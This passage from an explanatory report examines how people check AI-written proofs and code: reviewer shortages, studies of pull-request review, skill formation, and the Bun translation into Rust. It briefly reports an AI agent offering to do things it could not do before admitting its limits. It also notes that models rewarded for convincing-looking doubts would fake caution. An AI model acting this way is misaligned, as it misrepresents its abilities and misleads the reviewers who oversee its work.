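| One manuscript for each of the 372 groups of related results, 40 hours each | 14,880 | 9 |
| All 722 manuscripts, 40 hours each | 28,880 | 17 |
| All 722 manuscripts, two readers for 40 hours each | 57,760 | 34 |

None of these totals is very large when spread over the whole profession. If the more than 7,000 people who signed the Fields medallists' declaration split the 28,880 hours equally, each would read for about four hours. At $100 an hour, the reading would cost roughly $2.9 million, which OpenAI could easily pay.

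But most of those people couldn't check most of the manuscripts. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a subfield can audit new results no faster than its available expert hours divided by the hours each audit takes. Suppose a subfield has 20 specialists who can each spare 50 hours a year, or 1,000 hours in total. If each manuscript takes 40 hours, they can check 25 a year. If AI companies publish 60 a year in that subfield, 35 more go unchecked every year, and mathematicians in other fields can't help much.

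The companies can produce more proofs at will. OpenAI says that the average result in October took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Specialists take years to train and have their own research to do, so they will naturally turn first to the results they find exciting. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich saying that a person who had proved one of the October results would get "an instant Fields Medal". A proof like that will attract readers without a rota, but the several hundred other results need one.

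Funding could provide some of the missing time, for instance through the grants and conferences that the advisory group wants companies to pay for. Tao would rather the profession gave less credit for being the first to prove something and more for refereeing and explaining. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit made similar recommendations about hiring and incentives, and urged departments to adopt the ones they can now. They concede that many of these changes may temporarily give faculty more work. That work would fall largely to the same experts who are supposed to be reading the proofs.

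## How do software teams organise the review of machine-written code?

Software teams have to decide what to do with every pull request, usually within days, whereas a mathematical manuscript can sit unread for years. Review queues have grown as teams have adopted coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run tests and open pull requests on their own. When reviewers can't keep up, a team can let changes wait, merge them with less checking, or automate some of the checking. One company that researchers followed for more than two years did all three.

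### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

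The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, not counting people who were active for fewer than three months. AI accounts for only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, from comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, was that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46. Whatever the cause, the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

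The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The AI reviewers probably did not make up for the decline in human review, since *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) associates them with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

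The falling percentages hide the fact that people were doing more reviewing than before. If the starting shares held in early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests the company had at that time, the numbers changed roughly as follows:

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
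| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. Nearly nine in ten of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review. Reviewers can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so these counts don't measure how closely anyone read the code. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer.

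Pull requests that reviewers commented on became slower to merge. Before the surge, one in ten took longer than about 63 hours from the first edit to the merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more of the work skipped these reviewers. Towards the end, an automatic system was approving some pull requests after an AI review.

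### Why a flat revert rate proves little

Less human review might do no harm if the merged code were as good as before, and two simple measures suggest that it was. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed "essentially flat", according to He and colleagues, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

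The merge rate can't show whether review stayed rigorous, because reviewers who become more lenient will merge more bad changes too. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Probably nobody would notice the online shop's mistake over discount vouchers. Even if somebody did, a programmer would correct the line instead of restoring the old version. The shop's revert rate would therefore be the same whether or not the reviewer had asked about vouchers.

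He and colleagues add that developers may use AI for safer changes, and that neither measure covers outages or code that is hard to maintain. They also point out that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the revert rate. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

The researchers therefore also looked for repairs. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

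This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, and they can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to count. A more direct test would be to have an experienced developer review a random sample of pull requests that nobody commented on, as thoroughly as she would have before the surge, and count the faults she finds.

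### Who checks the agents' work on GitHub?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular repositories on GitHub, where much open-source software is developed in public. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent and only AI reviewers for another 23 per cent. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent.

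Many of these repositories may record little human review of anything, so little recorded review of agents' work doesn't show that people have stopped checking work because a machine wrote it. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with pull requests from both people and agents, human reviewers took part in 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the people's. The true rates of human checking are probably higher for both groups, because the researchers couldn't tell silent approval from neglect and counted both as no review.

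*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without detectable AI use, so if reviewers are paying less attention, this affects code that people write themselves too.

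*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the merged open-source changes it studied, all made with AI help, received no review or comment from anyone other than the author. Among the AI-assisted changes, developers who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes people wrote without AI, so a project's habits do not easily explain it. Polished code may have made newcomers look more reliable, or newcomers may have used AI mainly for small, safe changes.

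Human review of machine-written code has become more common in some settings and less common in others. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public repositories and found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 per cent, the rate for human-written pull requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, human review became less common. They also cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. These findings are compatible, because a project can start to require human review while each reviewer gradually becomes less careful.

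### More comments, but fewer questions

When people do review an agent's work, they often spend time managing the agent. Duma and colleagues studied repositories where both people and agents open pull requests. They classified 26 per cent of the human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 per cent on people's pull requests.

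*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. Conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code were 11.8 per cent longer than those about human-written code. One of the paper's examples suggests that the extra length may come from agents agreeing to do things they can't, rather than from more careful review. A reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said that it couldn't create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. At the end, the reviewer asked the agent to mention such limits before offering to do something.

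The comparison also has less data behind it than the total suggests, because humans reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3 per cent. In most of the others, a person or an AI system reviewed code that people had written.

When reviewers opened a conversation about human-written code, 31 per cent of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. For agents' code, the figure was 17 per cent. Reviewers were much more likely on agents' code to suggest a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness. Perhaps agents submit simpler changes that need less explanation, or perhaps reviewers see little point in asking an agent for its reasons.

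### What reviewers say they would do

Repository records don't show what reviewers were thinking beyond what they wrote. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking each how they handle both human-written and AI-written pull requests. Sixty-five per cent said they initially trust the AI-written ones less. Fifty-three per cent reported high or very high initial trust in human-written pull requests, compared with 16 per cent for AI-written ones.

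The respondents also said they would be stricter about approving AI-written code. If they were uncertain about part of a change and had no time to verify it, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-written pull request, while 19.4 per cent would block a human-written one. They were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code. For such code, 55 per cent said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29 per cent for human-written code.

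The survey's findings look very different from what happened at a company where silent approvals doubled. One reason may be that people with strong views about AI-written code, or who take review unusually seriously, were more likely to reply. The researchers emailed nearly 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received 261 responses, so fewer than 7 per cent of those emailed replied.

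Even a representative survey would record only what reviewers intend to do. A reviewer can believe that she blocks code she can't verify, then approve some at the end of a day with ten pull requests still waiting. The question about blocking also assumed that the reviewer knew she was uncertain. If polished code keeps her from doubting it, she would approve a faulty change without applying her stricter rule. In the experiment with 385 developers, researchers could observe review decisions, and an AI label had no detectable effect on those decisions.

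Surveys are better at showing what reviewers think they need. Respondents said they relied less on an author's track record when the author was an AI system, and more on the expertise of the person who prompted it and on whether the change was small. For AI-written code, 29.3 per cent named unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review, compared with 14.6 per cent for human-written code.

Agarwal and colleagues collected a much larger body of opinion, 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to code a sample of 3,100. Practitioners disagreed sharply. Some wanted to hand review over to AI entirely, while others feared that developers would stop building the understanding that review used to require. The researchers used these opinions to build a causal theory in which whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises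 the process.

The theory is plausible and testable. But the evidence for it consists of what people chose to publish, including vendors' advertising and perhaps AI-written text, so it can't show how common any of these effects are. In the same study's repository data, agents' pull requests receive either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent is counted as an author or a reviewer.

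### Nobody to ask

That choice affects more than the count. When the online shop's reviewer asked whether `total` was the price before or after vouchers, he was asking somebody who had thought about the function, or at least knew it was her job to find out. Suppose she had instead described the customer's complaint to an agent, glanced at its correction and opened the pull request. She could pass his question to the agent and paste in the reply. The reply might well be right, but it would be new text to check, and it might not explain why the code was actually written that way.

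Suppose next that she reads the agent's correction carefully and merges it herself. The code has in one sense had a human review, but the reviewer also decided what the agent should do. If she has misunderstood the shop's rule about vouchers, the agent will probably build the mistake into the code, and she will approve it for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent.

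Developers often complain that people submit AI-generated code without reading or understanding it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News about low-quality AI output. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Others said that colleagues left the thinking to them and gave each review comment to the AI system as its next prompt. Another asked submitters whether they knew what their code did and, when they didn't, refused to approve it. The researchers found the posts by searching for "AI slop", so the posts come mainly from people with a grievance and can't be used to estimate how many submitters behave this way.

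Software has always contained code whose author has left. But during review the author was nearly always still there, and she passed some of what she knew to a second person by answering questions. If nobody understands the code when the team merges it, the team starts out like the second group in Peter Naur's compiler example, which had the code but not the understanding behind it. If the person who instructed the agent kept her instructions, the team at least has a record of what she wanted, though not of why the agent chose one solution over another.

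### Rules inside teams

Many teams have responded with rules meant to return some of the work to the submitter. One poster in the study by Baltes and colleagues described a team that received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each pull request needs only one reviewer, each person has five to review a day. Developers typically told Dorner and colleagues that they spend three hours a week on review, which would allow about seven minutes for each pull request.

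The simplest rule is a size limit. Another poster's team refuses to review anything longer than 500 lines. At the company He and colleagues studied, an average of 14 per cent of a developer's pull requests in April 2026 were at least that long, up from 10 per cent before the productivity target. A limit stops a developer from submitting 2,000 lines at once, but she can ask the agent to split them into five pull requests. The reviewers then have just as much to read and may find it harder to see how the parts fit together.

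Some teams require submitters to review their own code before asking anyone else to, so the person who saved time on the writing does the first reading. But a colleague can't tell from the pull request whether the submitter reviewed it. A live walkthrough, in which the submitter explains the code and answers questions, is much harder to fake and shows the reviewer directly whether the submitter understands the change. It resembles Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on their proof. Walkthroughs take up both people's time, though, so a team with 30 pull requests a day can do them only for the most important ones.

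Ownership rules are also common. One organisation's policy reads, "It is never acceptable to shift responsibility to AI." Such a rule settles who answers for a failure, which some of the developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues said also matters for legal reasons. It gives submitters a reason to understand their code but doesn't ensure that they do. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a companion paper that appears to use the same 239 respondents, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers don't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They want a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and someone who will answer questions and maintain the code after it is merged.

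A fourth kind of rule requires people to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps only if the reviewer then does something differently, and it becomes less informative as AI use spreads. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests carried an AI label, so the label did little to help reviewers identify which ones needed more attention.

These rules are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. The posts that Baltes and colleagues collected describe what teams do but don't show whether fewer faults get through as a result. A company could test a rule with fairly little effort by introducing it in some randomly chosen teams first and comparing the faults later found in their code with those found in other teams' code.

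He and colleagues recommend starting from the shortage of reviewers. A company should set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. The online shop might accept corrections to its help pages automatically but require a person to read any change that affects prices. Size would be a poor basis for this decision, because the shop's correction to its delivery charge was only one line long.

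### Open-source projects, from permission to ban

Companies can discipline an employee who keeps submitting code she hasn't read, but open-source projects accept contributions from strangers, and volunteers often review them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. According to Baltes and colleagues, AI-generated reports had used up the maintainers' time without revealing any real flaws.

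Hora and Robbes found written policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues in the companion paper. Of these policies, 78 per cent permit AI help, 74 per cent require human involvement and 51 per cent require disclosure. A later analysis of 281 policies had similar results. Some projects reject AI-generated contributions because of doubts about their origin, their quality or who is accountable for them. More permissive projects hold contributors responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining what they submit.

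A ban protects reviewers before they have spent any time on a contribution, but it is hard to enforce. One developer in the posts about AI slop complained about comments that seemed AI-written, but said "I just can't prove it". A ban also gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, an objection Timothy Chow raised to a special rule for AI-written proofs. If they hide it, the reviewer has the same code to check and less information about it. A disclosure rule also depends on honesty, but contributors lose less by obeying it.

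The best available evidence on whether policies work is an analysis by Chen and colleagues, which the companion paper also summarises. Projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure and richer discussion during review, and their code quality also differed. This association is encouraging, but it does not show that the policies caused the improvement, because projects choose whether to adopt one. Projects with attentive maintainers may be more likely both to write a policy and to discuss contributions at length.

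Defensive measures may also keep out people projects want to attract. Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Reviewers may have become warier of strangers, or strangers' contributions may have got worse. An older study by Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors made up nearly half of contributors to popular GitHub projects but supplied under 2 per cent of the changes. A project that turned them all away would lose little code but might lose some future reviewers.

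## Do people understand the machine-written work they accept?

Many projects hold contributors responsible for understanding what they submit, but they can't enforce this without a way to check that understanding. Correct work used to be fairly good evidence that its author understood it, but it no longer is, because a person can submit an AI system's work without learning anything from it.

### Four tests

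Suppose a programmer at the online shop has merged an agent's version of the delivery-charge function, and a colleague wants to know whether she understands it. He could ask her to explain why the function uses the price after vouchers, to predict the delivery charge on a £55 order with a £10 voucher, or to modify the function so that members get free delivery from £30. He could also quiz her on the ideas behind the code.

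A tester can check whether a programmer understands a function that an agent wrote by asking her to explain it, predict its output, or change it. An explanation is the easiest to fake, because she can repeat one that the agent wrote. A prediction is harder to fake, because the tester can run the program and compare, but she could trace the calculation correctly without knowing why it is there. Changing the function is closest to what she needs the understanding for, but it takes longest to test.

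Mathematicians can similarly ask for an outline of the idea, a guess at which step fails if one assumption is dropped, or a proof of a slightly stronger theorem. Will Sawin proved such a theorem in response to the unit distance proof. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, OpenAI emailed him at the start of a weekend, and by Monday he had decided to write a paper improving on the result.

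Companies' ordinary records don't show whether people understand the machine-written work they accept. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and little about whether they are learning new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

### A quiz on the code they had just written

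The best such study for programmers is a randomised experiment that Shen and Tamkin ran at Anthropic and reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a server's reply. One task was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run.

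Everyone had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, what given pieces of code do, and what is wrong with faulty ones. The researchers left out questions that required writing code, to avoid penalising syntax errors.

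The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give 17 per cent). They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task and four of those without AI ran out of time. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the true gap could plausibly be between about one point and about seven.

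The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. This comparison was not part of the original plan, but a plausible reason for the gap is that developers without AI had more practice fixing errors. The typical developer in that group ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as calling a function without waiting for it to run, and people who had to fix them learned how Trio works.

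Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the developers with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
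| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by size, these groups average about 51 per cent, which puts the developers without AI at roughly 66 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three rows did about half as well. The two at the top got their code from the AI system, as the delegators did, but then questioned it.

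The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant but let the developers choose how to use it, so the results don't establish that asking questions protects understanding. Those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and an average over two people means very little. Developers who typed out the AI system's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in, which suggests that, as with the hard-to-read fonts, extra effort helped only when it went into thinking about the problem.

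The developers who had AI had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than those without it did, and some said in their comments that they had been "lazy" or wished they had read the generated code more closely.

### What the quiz leaves open

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects that people have treated the experiment as proof that AI makes them slower and dumber. The AI group was slightly faster. It learned less about one library in about half an hour, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Participants had been told to finish as fast as they could and had no reason to expect to use the library again. Over half had at least seven years' coding experience, so they were not beginners who might never learn to program.

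Anthropic describes the experiment as a test of whether AI use made developers less likely to understand the code they had just written. But the quiz covered Trio in general, so a developer could understand her own twenty lines well enough to change them and still do badly. The experiment also compares people who used AI with people who wrote the code themselves, and neither group matches a reviewer, who reads code that somebody else produced. Researchers would have to compare reviewers of AI-written code with reviewers of a colleague's code to find out whether teams understand less than before. Shen and Tamkin list help from other people as a comparison they did not make.

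Other evidence agrees with this finding but adds little independent support. The same researchers found an even larger gap in a pilot with 20 people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people practise an elite skill, found a shift in practice style between cohorts that is consistent with AI help. It does not claim that AI caused the shift, and relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for causal evidence.

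The pilots also showed that any company testing its staff may struggle to keep them from using AI. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

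A developer could probably have learned the two Trio tasks properly in an afternoon, but much larger pieces of machine-written code are now in use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer in charge and up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

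The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 63 lines a minute without sleeping. Instead he had at least two more copies of Claude review each piece of code. They received the change without the reasoning behind it, along with instructions to assume the change was wrong. He merged the translation once it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. He also compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

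Much of what Sumner learned was therefore about the process. At one point Claude began writing long comments to justify workarounds. He took their length as a sign that the code was bad and told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. After a few hours the problem was gone. The comments, though machine-written, had alerted him to bad code much as natural friction alerts a reader to problems in a proof.

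Sumner argues that his team can maintain the result because "anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code". This is reasonable, since he wrote the first version of Bun himself and told Claude to keep its structure, so what Naur would have called the team's theory of the program should still mostly apply. Rust also makes part of that theory unnecessary. In Zig, a programmer has to remember to release each piece of memory exactly once, and many of Bun's bugs came from getting this wrong. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

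But the claim fails in an instructive way. Bun lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. One of them, in simplified form, was:

```text
assert(add_file(f) == expected)           # Zig
debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)    # Rust
```

Both lines check that adding a file gave the expected result. The Zig program always adds the file, but Rust leaves out the whole second line, including the call that adds the file, when it builds the version for users. As a result, the feature worked in test builds but broke for some users. A programmer who fully understood the Zig could have found the Rust familiar and predicted the wrong behaviour.

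Nineteen known faults is a small number for a project of this size, but it doesn't measure how well the team understands the code. Tests found most of the mistakes before the merge, and would have done so whether or not anyone understood the code. Sumner's statement about maintenance is his own assessment, made two months after the merge, of work done with his employer's product. A better test would be to have his engineers change unfamiliar parts of the Rust code without AI, and compare their speed and mistakes with those made in similar changes to the old version.

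Bun is also a favourable case, because people already understood the program that Claude translated. If an agent had written half a million lines from a description of what users wanted, there would have been no human author who knew why the parts fitted together as they did.

### How AI systems explain a proof

A new proof is more like that second case, since its readers have no earlier version to compare it with and depend on the text. Tao complains that AI-written proofs linger on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones, sometimes actively obscuring them. They also often lack the overview that lets a mathematician decide whether a proof is worth reading. A reader could correctly answer questions about most pages of such a proof and still be unable to say what the new idea was. Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than anyone can make them readable.

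In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked three models to write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, his axioms and the earlier propositions. The researchers compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

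They measured how similar two proofs are by dividing the number of sources that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If Heath's proof cites four propositions and a model's proof cites those four plus four definitions, the similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. The Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Heath. About 40 per cent of their citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues conclude that AI systems tend to build "from the ground up", while people cite established results.

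An average Opus run cited more earlier propositions than Heath's text does, about 2,150 compared with 1,640. Those propositions made up a smaller share of the run's citations (about 3,575 in total, compared with Heath's 1,889) because Opus cited definitions and axioms nearly six times as often. This is partly because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid relies on many of his definitions without mentioning them. The researchers classified about 68 per cent of the Opus proofs as following the same line of argument as Heath's at a different level of detail.

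In another 27 per cent, the model took a different route, and here the description fits better. Proposition 18 of Book V says, in modern notation, that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Heath's proof cites three earlier propositions about ratios and argues by contradiction. The model went back to Euclid's definition, under which a : b = c : d means that, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. A direct argument from this definition is short. When n is greater than m,

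$$m(a+b) > nb \iff ma > (n-m)b \iff mc > (n-m)d \iff m(c+d) > nd,$$

and the same holds with "equal to" or "less than" in place of "greater than". When n is at most m, m(a + b) is always greater than nb, and m(c + d) is always greater than nd, so the two sides agree again.

A reader who has forgotten the three earlier propositions may well prefer this version. But it doesn't show her how the theorem relates to them, and such connections are much of what there is to understand in a long theory. Li and colleagues suggest that proofs that keep going back to the foundations will be harder to read, but they did not test this on readers.

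When the researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations barely changed. However, Heath is the only human in the comparison. Two geometry teachers who wrote out the proofs independently might also agree only 37 per cent of the time, in which case the models' disagreement with Heath would be unremarkable.

It is also doubtful whether the finding carries over to research. In the second batch of First Proof, failed solutions often gave a citation at the central step instead of the argument needed, which is nearly the opposite pattern. Euclid's propositions are easy for current models, and the researchers gave the models a closed list of sources. A model may be more likely to assume that a published proof exists when it can't produce its own.

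### Readers of the autumn's proofs

People who have tried to read the new research proofs give mixed reports. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct. James Maynard of Oxford, one of the Fields medallists who signed the September declaration, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. They were speaking within two weeks of the announcement, and specialists often need longer than that with a human proof of the same length.

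The October manuscripts pose the same problem on a larger scale. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicted that mathematicians would need years to work out exactly what the manuscripts contain. Many are more than 100 pages long, and OpenAI published its agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the solved problems. At the end of October, Hindustan Times called the AI companies' recent papers "almost impenetrable to human minds".

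Other mathematicians seemed to have no trouble understanding what the model had done. thezvi quotes Alex Kontorovich on the "quasi-Riemann" result, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that none of these points lies to the right of a particular vertical line. Kontorovich explained that until October, mathematicians could rule them out only in a region that gets thinner higher up, while the new result rules them out in a whole strip.

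Kontorovich and the complaining readers may not disagree, because he was explaining the theorem and Maynard was talking about a proof. Experts can grasp the theorem at once because they know the earlier work. A mathematician can be delighted by a statement and see what follows from it without knowing why it is true. Enthusiasm about the October results is therefore weak evidence of how many of the proofs anyone understands.

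### Explanations on request

One answer to these complaints is that AI systems can also explain. Readers of a difficult paper can now ask a model about any line, as often as they like, instead of having to write to the author or find a colleague who knows the subject. An AI system also produced the series of illustrated explanations of the leading October results that thezvi links to.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives this answer some support. Developers asked the assistant for explanations more often than for anything else, making 79 such requests compared with 51 for code, and those who asked only about concepts did not seem to be worse off. But the experiment also shows that having help available is not always enough. Of the 25 developers whose recordings the researchers could analyse, 21 asked for at least one explanation, yet about half of the group still did badly on the quiz.

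Trio was also an easy subject for the assistant because people had already written documentation for it. An assistant explaining a new proof has no such documentation to draw on, and a reader who can't follow the proof will have trouble noticing errors in the explanation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the same trouble with far simpler material.

Another answer is that hardly anyone ever understood a large project as a whole. Bun, for example, is about a fifth C++ and includes a JavaScript engine, a database and an encryption library that other teams wrote. Sumner's engineers could use these for years without studying them line by line. Mathematicians rely on the classification of finite simple groups in much the same way.

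In those cases, however, different people understood different parts. When the database has a problem, Bun's engineers can ask somebody who maintains it. They can also ask someone about the translated code, as long as the people who knew the Zig version stay and keep up with the changes. If no one has worked through a proof, no specialist can yet explain even a single chapter. OpenAI has promised to pay for a series of conferences on its October results, which could produce such specialists.

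## Can the lost cues be restored or replaced?

Readers without a specialist to ask need another way to decide which parts of a machine-written proof or program to check most closely. Researchers have tried highlighting doubtful code, ranking files by risk, training models to write solutions that are easier to check, and having a second AI system review the work first. Authors can also publish the tests they ran and the gaps they know about.

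### When a mark is worth following

A mark helps a reader find errors only if it appears more often on steps that are wrong, or hard enough to go wrong, than on the rest. We can measure this by dividing the error rate among marked steps by the rate among unmarked ones. A ratio of 1 means the marks don't help, and a lower ratio means they mislead. In the best case of the invented 40-step proof, each of the eight marked steps had a 10 per cent chance of containing the error and each of the other 32 had about 0.6 per cent, which gives a ratio of 16.

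A developer could easily instruct a model to write with more friction, for example by apologising before some lemmas and proving others with unusual care. If the model adds these touches for style, the ratio is 1. It could well be lower, since the most carefully written parts of the solutions in First Proof were the routine steps. Rewarding a model for doubts that readers find convincing wouldn't help, because the reward would depend on what readers expect rather than on where the errors are.

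A label on a whole document, such as "Early Draft" or "AI-generated", can make readers more careful, but it can't show them which steps to check.

### Highlighting improbable code

Software can highlight the tokens (words, symbols or fragments) to which a language model gave a low probability when it wrote them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared these highlights with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to change.

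Thirty programmers at a large technology company each did three small Python tasks, and each task came with a faulty solution by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They did one task without highlights and one with each kind of highlight. To find the tokens likely to need changing, the researchers had earlier asked six other programmers per task to correct the same solutions, and then highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Each kind of highlight covered about 200 characters in total.

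| | No highlights | Improbable tokens highlighted | Likely edits highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens that programmers changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

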